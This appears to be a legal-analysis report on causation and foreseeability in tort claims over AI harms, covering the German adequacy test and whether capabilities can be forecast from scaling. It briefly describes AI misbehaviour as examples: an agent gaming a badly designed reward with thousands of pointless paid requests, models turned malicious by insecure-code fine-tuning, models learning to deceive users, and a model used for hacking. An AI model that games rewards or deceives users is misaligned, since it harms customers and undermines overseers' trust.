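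Even Weil needs some limit on how broadly a danger can be described. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines that Meta releases a model openly and Chinese laboratories learn from it. Their progress puts pressure on OpenAI, which takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Weil finds it implausible to hold Meta liable. Yet people have warned for years that an open release could speed up a race and lead to someone getting hurt, which is a broad description of the same events.

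Supporters of the broad view can reply that a claimant must still prove carelessness and factual cause. That is a fair reply in negligence, where a developer who took proper care isn't liable however broadly the court describes the harm. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, so a limit that excluded nothing would leave the claimant to prove little more than a defect and factual cause, and any harm has many factual causes. A broad description also deters less well than Lior hopes, because an engineer who learns only that the model will do something harmful doesn't know what to fix.

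Any event becomes unforeseeable if it is described narrowly enough. No driver can predict the exact spot, second and angle of a collision. The effect is extreme with language models, because almost any long answer, even a harmless one, is very improbable word for word. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, mentions that Claude, Anthropic's model, filled a vending machine with tungsten cubes, and says it would be impossible to ask people to foresee this. That is true if the description has to include tungsten, but it is much easier to foresee that an inexperienced automated shopkeeper would buy unsuitable stock.

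Rane also reports the more sceptical view of legal realists, who suspect that judges decide who ought to pay and then choose words like "foreseeable" to fit. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this, since people rate an outcome as more foreseeable when the victim is a child or a disabled person. A victim's vulnerability can be a good reason to take more care, but a juror's pity for the victim doesn't make the accident more likely to happen.

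### Tying the description to something outside the dispute

A judge can make the choice less arbitrary by starting from the precaution that the developer should have taken. As Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), someone who sues for negligence already has to identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and not building or deploying the system does not count. The accounting firm could say that the developer should have rewarded only useful look-ups, or read some transcripts to see whether the model used what it found. Either step would have reduced pointless requests to any paid service, so the judge would describe the behaviour as making pointless requests because training had rewarded them. "Something harmful" is too broad, because only withholding the model would have prevented every kind of harm, while a description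 limited to the 9,000 registry requests is too narrow, because no engineer would build a safeguard for one company record.

This works well for the burning rat, where keeping gasoline away from flames would have prevented the explosion whatever carried the fire. It works less well for *Doughty*. Handling the cover carefully would have prevented the eruption as well as any splash, so the injured man would have won under this approach. A precaution can also prevent an injury by luck. Suppose a developer should have delayed a release by a month to finish a security test, and during that month a user follows the model's bad medical advice. The delay would have prevented the harm, but the security test had nothing to do with medicine. So the description should cover only behaviour that gave someone a reason to take the precaution, and the claimant should be able to state that reason without mentioning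 the accident.

The categories that the developer itself tracks are useful because they existed before the dispute. If a company tests each new model for reward hacking, it can hardly claim that reward hacking is too vague a category to foresee, since its engineers evidently found that level of description practical. The weakness of relying on these categories is that the developer chooses them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, and using their own test categories against them would add to that. Tracking a category should therefore count against the developer, but a developer should not be cleared just because it didn't track one. Other companies' categories offer a check, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

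Ramakrishnan's own proposal uses categories that developers don't control. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, he would let the claim go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Although the proposal is about proving fault, it also suggests how broadly to describe the behaviour. Hacking into bank accounts to take money is theft, however the model got in. This would help the accounting firm less, because wasting a customer's money on useless requests resembles incompetence more than crime. The firm would have to rely on the other half of the proposal, which covers behaviour that clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect of a safe model.

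The purpose of the violated rule can also determine the level of description. On Abnormal Use's reading of the burning-rat case, the duty to warn about gasoline and flames already identifies the danger as fire. A rule that specific leaves little to argue about, but a general duty to take reasonable care identifies no particular danger, so a claimant who relies on it has to go back to naming the missing precaution.

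## How to apply the adequacy test

Once the behaviour is described, a judge can ask how much the developer's act raised the probability of a harm fitting that description. The answer depends heavily on what the judge may take into account. German lawyers argued about that for decades before their courts settled on a formula that treats facts about the case differently from general knowledge.

### From von Kries to Traeger

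The idea came from Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist who also wrote on probability. *Die Theorie der adäquaten Verursachung* (1993) credits his 1888 paper with the first explicit use of probabilistic causation in German legal theory. The paper's central concept is objective possibility. He had developed it in a book on probability two years earlier, according to *Kries の適合的因果論をめぐる誤解*, a Japanese article on misreadings of von Kries.

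An act is an adequate cause of a harm if, given only a general description of the circumstances, the act makes the harm appreciably more likely. "More likely" means that the harm would follow in a larger share of the situations that fit the description. For example, the exact movement of a hand determines how a die lands, but about a sixth of the movements that fit the description "someone throws a die" produce a six. Loading the die raises that share, whatever the players believe. In von Kries's best-known example, a coachman loses his way through his own fault and lightning kills his passenger. The passenger would have lived on the right road, but the coachman's mistake is not an adequate cause of the death, because taking a wrong turning doesn't generally make lightning more likely to strike.

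The share depends on how detailed the description is, so someone has to decide which circumstances to include. Germany's highest civil court, the BGH (1951), compared three writers' different answers in a case about a canal lock.

| | Circumstances that count | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| von Kries | those that the person who acted knew or could have known | too narrow for strict liability and contract |
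| Rümelin | all that existed anywhere at the time, even if they came to light only later | too wide to exclude unfair results |
| Traeger | those that an "optimal" observer could have recognised, plus any others that the person who acted knew | adopted |

Rümelin's version is too broad. Suppose a taxi driver makes a passenger miss her train. She takes the next one, which derails because of a hidden crack in an axle. The crack already existed when the taxi was late. If the crack counts as a circumstance, the delay made an injury very likely, and the taxi driver is an adequate cause of it. Rümelin himself narrowed his theory for cases in which the act merely brought the victim to the place or time of the accident.

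The same problem would arise with every AI model, because a model's weights at release already contain whatever tendencies it will later show. If a judge counted even those that nobody could have detected, almost any harm from an undesigned tendency would look likely from the start.

Traeger's version, published in 1904, avoids this. An act is an adequate cause if it generally and appreciably raised the objective possibility of a harm of the kind that occurred. Written as a comparison, the test is whether

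P(harm of this kind | act, K) appreciably exceeds P(harm of this kind | no act, K)

where K stands for the circumstances in the table's last row. The vertical bar means "given". The notation is modern, but it makes plain that a high probability is not enough. If the harm was just as likely without the act, the act is not an adequate cause.

German courts also word the test negatively, which can give a different answer. In *RGZ 133, 126* (1931), decided by the Reichsgericht, the BGH's predecessor, a car had hit a pedestrian who crossed a road without looking. The lower court blamed only the driver, who could easily have avoided him. The Reichsgericht held that the pedestrian's carelessness was also an adequate cause, because it could lead to such an accident in ordinary conditions and not only in very peculiar and improbable ones. In the traffic of the time, it was not inconceivable that a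 car would pass just then.

The negative wording excludes freak accidents but doesn't require a comparison. In the earlier table, the careless look-up reward raised the chance that the model would cost some customer money from 98% to only 99%. Such a loss is not a freak accident, so the reward would probably pass the negative wording but fail the comparison. The BGH treated the two wordings as essentially the same. The comparison is the safer guide for AI models, because a widely used model will cause almost every common kind of harm at some point.

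### The lock case

On 27 July 1948, lock staff at Datteln, on a canal in western Germany, let a barge and the motor ship *Edelweiss* lie side by side in the lock. Their instructions allowed this only up to a combined width of 11.75 metres, because the chamber narrowed from 12.77 metres at the upper water level to 12.31 at the lower. The skipper of the *Edelweiss* correctly gave her width as 6.67 metres. The barge's skipper said his vessel was 5 metres wide, which would have put the pair 8 centimetres under the limit, but it measured 5.87. Their combined width was therefore 12.54 metres, which fitted the chamber at the upper water level but not at the lower.

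The vessels jammed as the water fell, but they lay level and, as far as anyone could prove, undamaged. While the lock-keeper was away, two of the staff tried to float them free by refilling the chamber, which their instructions expressly forbade. The water rose 25 centimetres in a minute and a half. The *Edelweiss*, loaded with 360 tonnes of wheat, had only 15 centimetres of hull above the waterline, and it filled and sank. The crew escaped, and the insurer of the *Edelweiss* claimed 103,605 marks from the barge's owner.

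The BGH accepted that the false width was a but-for cause of everything that followed and an adequate cause of the jam. But it held that the court below had used the wrong standard to decide whether the false width was also an adequate cause of the sinking. That court had reasoned that, however badly the staff had behaved, the link would hold unless they had sunk the ship on purpose. It should have asked whether an optimal observer, at the moment the skipper gave the false figure, could normally have anticipated that staff would act like that. People who cause accidents are usually liable for clumsy attempts to put things right, but not for completely unusual interventions by people with no authority to intervene.

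The court listed the facts to examine, including the keeper's absence, the forbidden refilling when there was no hurry, the speed of the water and an unexplained power failure. Even if each was an ordinary risk of using a lock, the combination might not be. The court adopted the formula but sent the case back for more evidence, without deciding whether the barge's owner had to pay.

The chance of several failings occurring together depends on whether they are related. Suppose three failings each have a 20% chance. If they are unrelated, all three will occur together 0.8% of the time. But if one of them, the keeper's absence, raises the chance of each of the other two to 60%, the figure is 7.2%. One failing often makes another more likely, in AI deployments as in locks. For example, a customer who doesn't read an agent's warnings may also leave its spending limit off. Because enough detail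 makes any accident look improbable, the judge should count only the failings that were necessary for the harm to be of the kind already described.

### Two clocks

Under Traeger's test, the judge considers the circumstances that someone could recognise when the defendant acted. But the judge decides what was likely to follow from them using knowledge from the time of the judgment, or "the whole human experience available at the time a decision is made", in the English translation of the lock case.

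Later German commentary suggests that the translation is accurate on this point. In *Ausgewählte Kausalitätsprobleme aus der Praxis* (2019), Liebetrau and Seifert, two judges from Erfurt, also include all the empirical knowledge available "im Zeitpunkt der Beurteilung" (at the time of the assessment). They are less exact about the date for the circumstances, which they take as they stood "zur Zeit der Schädigung". That could mean the date of the injury rather than the date of the act. In the lock case, the BGH chose the moment of the false statement. Only a short time separated the act from the injury at Datteln, but a model may hurt someone a year after its developer trained it.

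Take again the model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes, and the user who lost his savings by following its advice. Suppose that anyone who examined the data closely would have found the holes, but that no researcher at the time suspected they could affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects. By the time of the trial, experiments have established the pattern. With invented figures, the best estimate of the chance that such a model would give malicious financial advice might look like this:

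| Experience applied | With the flawed code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| As it stood at training | 1.1% | 1% |
| As it stands at trial | 40% | 1% |

To test for adequacy, the judge uses the bottom row. The flawed code was recognisable when the developer trained the model. The link between flawed code and malicious advice is a matter of general experience, for which the judge relies on what is known at trial. The developer's choice is therefore an adequate cause of the loss, even though nobody could have predicted the loss when the developer made that choice.

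To decide fault, the judge uses the top row. Negligence depends on what a careful developer would have done at the time, and a careful developer had no reason to fear malicious financial advice. The claimant would therefore probably lose a negligence suit, unless the security holes were reason enough to reject the data. In that case, the protected-purpose test becomes important. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so the outcome can depend on the later date.

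*Doughty v Turner*, the English case about the asbestos-cement cover, shows the difference outside AI. Anyone could see the cover and the vat of hot liquid, and only the chemistry was unknown. Under Traeger's test, a judge would apply the chemistry as known at trial and very likely find that dropping the cover into the vat had raised the chance of a burn. The English judges asked what people could have foreseen at the time, and the injured man lost.

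The adequacy test uses knowledge that the defendant could not have had, because adequacy concerns how strongly an act tends to produce a harm, and that tendency existed before anyone discovered it. A court that ignored later research would have to decide cases on science it knew to be wrong. This may seem unfair to the defendant, but later research can also help them. If everyone once believed that a certain kind of training data was dangerous and experiments have since shown that it is harmless, using the data did not raise the possibility of harm.

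Much therefore depends on whether a late discovery is a circumstance or general experience. The finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code often turn malicious is general experience. If a saboteur slipped poisoned documents into this particular dataset, that is a circumstance, and it counts only if the developer knew about it or an optimal observer could have recognised it. Many discoveries can be described either way. One side may say "this model had learned to deceive its users" and the other "models trained with this kind of reward learn to deceive their users", each choosing the description that helps it. A reasonable check is whether the general claim holds for other models trained in the same way. The accident alone shouldn't count as general experience, since it proves that the harm was possible but is very little evidence of how often such training leads to it.

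The rule that the estimate uses the knowledge available at the time of judgment has less support than the rest of the formula. It didn't decide the lock case, because no relevant new knowledge about water or boats had emerged by then. The BGH even had the optimal observer forecast the staff's behaviour from the moment of the false statement, although under Traeger's formula the observer only supplies the circumstances and the judge makes the estimate. A developer's lawyer could argue from that passage that the observer must forecast with the knowledge available at that moment, but the formula and the commentary support using the knowledge available at judgment.

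### What an optimal observer can recognise

One objection to Traeger's version is that the optimal observer knows too much. If "recognisable" means recognisable by a perfect mind, the observer would notice everything, and Traeger's version would be no narrower than Rümelin's. The objection is weaker if the word means recognisable by methods that existed when the defendant acted. The test would then take the crack in the axle into account only if an inspection at the time could have found it.

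An observer could still recognise many of an AI model's tendencies, because testing can reveal ones that nobody can read from the weights. If a model gives malicious advice in one conversation out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random test conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches about 95% at 3,000 conversations. An observer could easily recognise such a tendency. If the advice appears only once in 10 million conversations, the same 3,000 tests would have about a 0.03% chance of revealing it. Traeger's formula doesn't limit how many tests the observer can run, so a court would have to set the limit.

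The result also depends on which act the claimant complains of. An observer can test the finished model when the developer releases it, but not when the developer chooses a reward, because the model does not exist yet. A claimant who relies on the release can therefore bring in many more circumstances, but must show what was wrong with releasing the model and not only with the reward. If the developer keeps selling the model after researchers report a new danger, that is a later act, and by then a careful developer would also know of the danger.

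The other half of Traeger's list covers what the developer itself knew, so a developer cannot rely only on what an outside observer could have recognised. If an employee knows something that no outsider could have recognised, such as the result of a private experiment, that may also count. This report later addresses the harder questions of which employees' knowledge belongs to the company and how to treat developers who announce that they expect surprises.

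### How much is appreciable

The formula gives no figure for "appreciably", and two decisions from the 1950s show how differently a court can treat a small increase.

In 1937 a car hit a man, and his right leg had to be amputated. Afterwards he walked with an artificial leg and two sticks. On 31 March 1945, he and two relatives were on their way to a bunker when artillery fire suddenly resumed. One relative ran into a house and the other hurried on to the bunker. The man was too slow to reach either, and a shell fragment killed him. His family sued over the 1937 accident for the support they had lost.

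The BGH (1952) was willing to assume that a man killed by shellfire would have survived if he had not been lame, but it still rejected the claim. It reasoned that shells can hit anyone and nobody can foresee where they will land, so lying down might have been safer than running. It concluded that lameness does not generally raise the risk of being hit appreciably.

That reasoning is not entirely convincing. The court compared running with staying put, but the accident had taken away his ability to reach shelter, which the court admitted gives some protection. A man who spends three times as long in the open under fire is roughly three times as likely to be hit. The result is easier to defend if the risk is assessed as of the date of the accident. Suppose that in 1937 the chance of eventually dying under shellfire was 1 in 10,000 for a healthy resident and 3 in 10,000 for a lame one. The risk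 has tripled, but it has grown by only 0.02 percentage points. The increase is appreciable as a ratio but not as a difference, and neither Traeger's formula nor the court's opinion specifies which measure to use.

A vaccine case had the opposite result. In 1946 the authorities in the province of Hanover ordered a general inoculation against typhus. One man developed a bacterial infection after his injections. It turned into a malignant tumour, and he died in February 1948. His widow and sons sued the state for breach of official duty and blamed the doctor. As a fallback, they claimed compensation because he had suffered for the public good. The courts accepted only this second claim.

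Such an infection seldom follows an inoculation, and it very rarely turns into cancer. The BGH (1955) nevertheless held that the inoculation was an adequate cause of his death. Rare as it was, the course of the illness did not lie outside all medical experience, and no independent act by anyone else had intervened. The judges refused to settle the matter by calculating how often such deaths occur. They also reasoned from a broader description. That an inoculation of some kind can kill is a matter of experience, they said, and a state statute of 1953 on inoculation injuries existed for that reason. It made no difference exactly how the death came about. (The statute came seven years after the injections, which fits the rule that judges apply experience as it stands when they decide.)

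The court also reasoned that a court may set the limit of liability "relatively wide" if the person who acted consciously accepted a remote risk, or would have acted the same way after considering it. The authorities would have ordered the inoculation even if they had foreseen a rare death. By the same reasoning, a developer that would have released its model despite a known one-in-a-million danger should not escape liability merely because the danger was small.

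The inoculation claim succeeded as a claim for compensation without fault, because the public had gained from the programme and one family had suffered the harm. The result therefore didn't punish anyone for a good decision, even though the inoculation was presumably worth its risks. The argument applies best to claims that don't depend on carelessness, since a developer whose release was justified will usually have won a negligence suit already. The rule also depends on what the developer would have done. After an accident, a company has every reason to insist that it would have held the model back, so records from before the release are better evidence.

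A large number of users also makes the effect of a developer's choice harder to measure. Suppose a careless training choice raises each user's yearly risk of a serious injury from 2 in 10 million to 10 in 10 million, and the model has 10 million users. The expected number of victims rises from two to ten, but the chance that at least one person is hurt rises only from about 86% to almost 100%, which makes the choice look nearly irrelevant. The risk to each user and the expected number of victims are better measures of the choice's effect, because the chance of at least one victim mostly reflects how many people use the model.

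### The value judgment in the formula

Critics can say that the test presents a decision about who ought to pay as a judgment of probability, and the BGH has more or less agreed. In the lock case, it wrote that the test was "not really of causation" and served to set fair limits to liability. In the shellfire case, it admitted that judges have discretion, especially near the lower limit of "appreciable", and based the doctrine on the general duty of good faith in the German Civil Code. It defended the uncertainty by pointing out that concepts such as good morals are no more exact.

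*Unravelling Causation in European Tort Laws* (Infantino and Zervogianni, 2019) gives evidence of how much room this leaves. It reports how lawyers from 16 European legal systems expect their courts to decide the same invented cases. In one case, a careless driver injures a pedestrian, who then catches pneumonia in a crowded hospital waiting room. Courts in ten of the systems would use the adequacy test, often together with other tests. The driver would probably have to pay for the pneumonia in three of those ten (Austria, Germany and Italy) and not in the other seven. The split is wide, though it may be overstated because the answers are predictions by one to three experts per country. Some of the experts said that the driver's compulsory insurance, or the possibility of suing the hospital, would influence courts.

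The experts also imagined different observers. The Austrian expert described an "objective" observer, the Czech an "optimal" one and the Portuguese an "experienced" one. In another case, a passer-by suffers a nervous breakdown after seeing a crashed motorcyclist burn. The Czech expert doubted that an optimal observer would imagine this when a car zigzags across the road, but the English, Italian and Lithuanian experts thought injuries to rescuers quite foreseeable.

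Comparing probabilities is still useful. It gives a clear answer in the coachman's case, and in other cases it makes each side state what they think the act changed. The BGH warned against applying the formula mechanically, but a judge who departs from the probabilities for reasons of fairness should give those reasons separately, as the court did in the inoculation case. Otherwise an outsider cannot tell whether a developer lost because its training was dangerous or because the developer was rich.

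### Working through a model's behaviour

The accounting firm whose agent requested the same record 9,000 times can serve as an example.

1. **Name the act and its date.** Here it is the choice to reward every look-up, useful or not, on the day training began. The comparison also needs an alternative, which is a reward for useful look-ups only.
2. **Keep the description already chosen.** The earlier analysis arrived at pointless requests to a paid service because training had rewarded them.
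3. **List the circumstances as of that date.** An optimal observer could recognise the reward rule, the absence of any check on usefulness and the plan to sell the model as an agent. Add anything else that the developer actually knew, such as a similar result in an unpublished trial. Leave out what people learned about this model only afterwards.
4. **Gather general experience as of today.** This includes research published since training on how models respond to such rewards, whichever side it favours.
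5. **Estimate the probability with and without the act.** Suppose the evidence supports the earlier invented figures of 30% with the careless reward and 6% with the better one, for a model that games a training measure and costs a customer money. That category is a little broader than the chosen description, so an expert should say whether the narrower one would change the comparison.
6. **Consider what other people did.** If the firm merely left a spending limit at its default setting, that is an ordinary failing, and the estimate should already allow for it. If an employee without authority overrode repeated warnings and raised the limit in the middle of the night, the case begins to resemble the lock.
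7. **Decide whether the increase is appreciable, and say why.** A rise from 6% to 30% is large both as a ratio and as a difference, so the reward is an adequate cause. When the two measures disagree, the judge has to choose between them openly, and may ask whether the developer would have gone ahead anyway.

The fifth step is the hardest. Courts could estimate the risks of locks and road crossings from long common experience, but people have much less experience with new training methods, and some of it goes out of date within months.

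### Austria, Switzerland and later German practice

Austria's Supreme Court (OGH) held in 1978 that the adequacy test is objective and does not depend on what the wrongdoer could foresee. The test can still be met if another cause contributed to the harm, even an unusual one, as long as its occurrence was not wholly extraordinary. In 2016 the OGH added that nobody has to foresee the exact form or amount of the damage, only that the conduct could lead to such a result. A developer in Austria would therefore gain little by showing that a model's particular error was a surprise.

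The Austrian test still excludes some claims. The OGH rejected the claim of a man who shared an unusual name with a minor character in a novel and blamed the book for a fall in his practice's income. A few months later, in 2014, it held that someone who carelessly forgot a frying pan on the stove was an adequate cause of a firefighter's injury. Swiss courts also use adequacy in liability law and social insurance, but they apply it differently in each.

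In Germany the test has become one filter among several. Sourlas's *Adäquanztheorie und Normzwecklehre bei der Begründung der Haftung* (1974) already described it as a doctrine no longer presented as a theory of causation. Since 1958 the courts have also considered the purpose of the violated rule. According to *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht*, from the Universität des Saarlandes, they now exclude damage that the rule does not protect against, as well as damage that fails the adequacy test. Liebetrau and Seifert place adequacy before protective purpose in the order of examination.

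Cases in which other people chose to cause the harm show why the adequacy test alone came to seem too generous to claimants. *Tort Law*, an index of translated German decisions from the University of Texas School of Law, summarises a 1972 case in which a Dutch army lorry collided with a car and blocked a road. Other drivers damaged the footway by driving over it to get past. The BGH found the damage adequately connected to the collision, since such behaviour was foreseeable. But the claim failed because the lorry driver had neither provoked nor compelled the others, and had no duty to keep them off the footway.

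## Could the capability have been predicted from scale?

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the computation it used for its last one. Unlike the old model, the new one can break into company networks without help, and a criminal uses it to rob a firm. The firm argues that a model of that size was bound to be good at hacking. The developer replies that abilities appear without warning. To apply the adequacy test, the judge must estimate how much the decision to train or release the model raised the possibility of such a break-in. That estimate depends partly on what an optimal observer could have known about the model's abilities before training, during training and at release.

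An observer might predict that an ability will appear, roughly when it will appear, or only how likely it is to appear. A probability is enough for the adequacy test, so a developer cannot answer the claim just by proving that nobody could have predicted the date.

### Extrapolating the loss

Researchers can forecast a model's loss quite accurately. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form:

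L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that the researcher estimates. The two fractions shrink as p and d grow, but the loss never falls below ε. If the developer divides its computation optimally between p and d, each hundredfold increase in computation removes the same proportion of the loss above ε.

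Suppose three training runs with 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² arithmetic operations reach losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The loss fell by 0.8 and then by 0.4, so another hundredfold increase in operations, to 10²⁴, should cut it by 0.2, to 1.9. If the reductions keep halving, the loss will approach a floor of 1.7. The drop from 2.1 to 1.9 would raise the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from about 12% to 15%.

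Such forecasts can be made in public and checked. Marin, a project that trains language models, publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before a training run of 10²³ operations. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model's loss was lower.

Longer extrapolations are riskier because small errors grow. If the second loss in the invented example had been 2.45 instead of 2.5, the forecast for 10²⁴ operations would move by 0.06, but the estimated floor would move by 0.16. Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in real runs. The laws they fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted well up to 268 million, but separate estimates of the floor varied widely. They needed about 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate law. With 4 or 16, they could see no law. So an observer who finds no pattern in a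 few small runs may have tuned them badly.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a jump

Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict its hacking ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with computer security. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability Salience Vector* that models with the same loss could differ in their accuracy on particular tasks, as could models trained with the same amount of computation on different mixtures of data.

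Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same chance of success at each. It completes about 0.1% of attempts at 50% per step, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%.

This arithmetic was behind the best-known dispute about emergent capabilities. In 2023, a year after Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps were a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring, and that a graded measure showed smooth improvement. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), however, Schaeffer's group still counted as emergent 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

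The mirage argument helps the claimant more than the developer. The harm still isn't gradual, since a burglar who completes nine steps out of ten stays outside, but a developer who measures the separate steps can see the ability coming while the overall score is still near zero. Marin forecasts accuracy in this way. Its model description *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* explains that the team first extrapolates the probability that a model gives to correct answers and then converts it into accuracy. Below about 10²¹ operations, accuracy on Marin's tests stays near chance, so the forecast has to come from the probabilities. Anyone using such a method can foresee that an ability is likely to come and roughly at what scale.

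### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Work since 2025 has complicated both sides of that dispute. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and data order in each training run. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a graph of their results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds. In one experiment, 200 models at each size learned addition from examples of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone could not explain them. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher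 with one model per size would have seen a sudden jump wherever a success followed a failure.

Retraining a large model from scratch hundreds of times costs too much, so the team took Qwen2.5, a family of language models, reset the last part of the network 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. Above 20%, all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10%.

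An observer with these results could state a probability but could not predict the outcome of a particular run. If, for example, 30% of models at one size acquire a hacking ability and 80% do at the next size up, a developer that chooses the larger size substantially raises the chance of that ability, even though it cannot know whether its own model will acquire it.

Size does not always determine which ability a model acquires. In another of the team's experiments, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Small models applied neither rule consistently. Most of the larger ones always used the correct rule, but some always used the wrong one. An observer could expect a larger model to apply one rule consistently without knowing which rule it would be.

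Random seeds matter only for decisions that the developer makes before training ends. If the claimant objects to the model's release, showing that another seed would have produced a harmless model helps the developer little, because it could already test the finished model by then.

### Warning signs inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind these differences. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it uses when predicting the next one. They studied Pythia, a family of models with saved checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat a sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task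 earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed.

The capability appeared when the model learned to attend to the right earlier words. The team took the first checkpoint that could do the task and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its components into the previous checkpoint. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one did, so those patterns were the main thing it had lacked, at least on the simple tasks the team tried.

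If an ability depends on simpler internal components, an observer might detect one of them before the ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by copying what came after it last time. Its known precursor is a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Models that formed the precursor earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the change was already under way.

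Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. It predicted the right interval for 10 out of 10 wider models, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But the warning of 975 steps no longer held when the learning rate or the number of examples per step changed. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor formed. For a precursor that forms at step 5,000, this rule predicts the ability at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. In a further test, the ability appeared within the predicted range in all five runs.

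False alarms were a bigger problem. Howe built a language in which the precursor was useful for something other than induction, and trained ten models in a way that prevented them from learning induction. The precursor still formed in all ten. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the precursor removed the false alarms.

An observer can therefore predict that this one ability will appear in small models, and roughly when. Howe says this has not been established for the largest models. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor, and developers of large models have no comparison runs in which the ability could not form. Nobody could fault the developer in the hacking case for missing a precursor that researchers have not yet found. But every developer can run ordinary tests on checkpoints, and these tests are getting faster. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs'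 Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate from a model's internal state whether it would solve a given problem. This cut an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes, with some loss of accuracy.

### From small experiments to large runs

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reported that average performance over many tasks could be predicted from the model's loss, but left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work. A claim for damages usually concerns one ability, so a predicted average is of limited use.

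Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance either fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret or followed no trend. Some tasks showed different patterns in different studies. For example, performance on a test of common-sense questions improved smoothly in one research group's models but went up and down in another's, although the two groups had used some of the same training data.

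*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It fits accuracy directly to training computation, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicts the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error below 3 percentage points. The two findings can be reconciled. The fit left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance because their results were too noisy, and models score near chance on tests of an ability that has not yet appeared. An observer can therefore forecast how much an ability that already shows in test scores will improve with a moderate increase in scale, but needs a more sensitive measure to forecast one that does not yet show.

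In the hacking case, if the old model already completed one break-in out of ten, an observer could expect a much larger model to complete more. If it completed none, its success on the separate steps of a break-in would be better evidence. Early checkpoints of the new model would also help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses substitutes for accuracy, measured in the first 80,000 training steps, to forecast performance on individual tasks at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much computation.

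Most of these methods become less reliable when the training data changes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss and the same pretraining data have the same abilities, and they warn that changing the data breaks this link. A developer that doubles the share of computer code while making its model larger can therefore fairly say that the old curve no longer applied. But an observer who knew about the extra code would have had a separate reason to expect more skill with computers.

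### What post-training changes

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model and train it with reinforcement learning. These steps, called post-training, can change its abilities considerably. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 7,000 models to estimate what post-training can achieve. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only about 2% of models should exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a test of hard mathematics problems.

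The team fitted these lines to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the line was within 2 percentage points of what the team intended. In mathematics the line kept rising, because newer models did better with the same computation. The scores of models straight from pretraining followed computation less closely, and some of these models scored lower than others that had used less. These models were already close to the line on knowledge tests, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions.

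An observer can therefore foresee roughly what a model could do after good post-training, but not what it will do after any particular kind. A developer that tests only the pretrained model may badly underestimate its abilities, which matters most if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then post-train the model. The date of the estimate also matters, given the rising line in mathematics. A judge who relies on experience available at trial may know of training methods that nobody had invented when the model was released. The developer could argue that a new method is a later event that no observer could have recognised.

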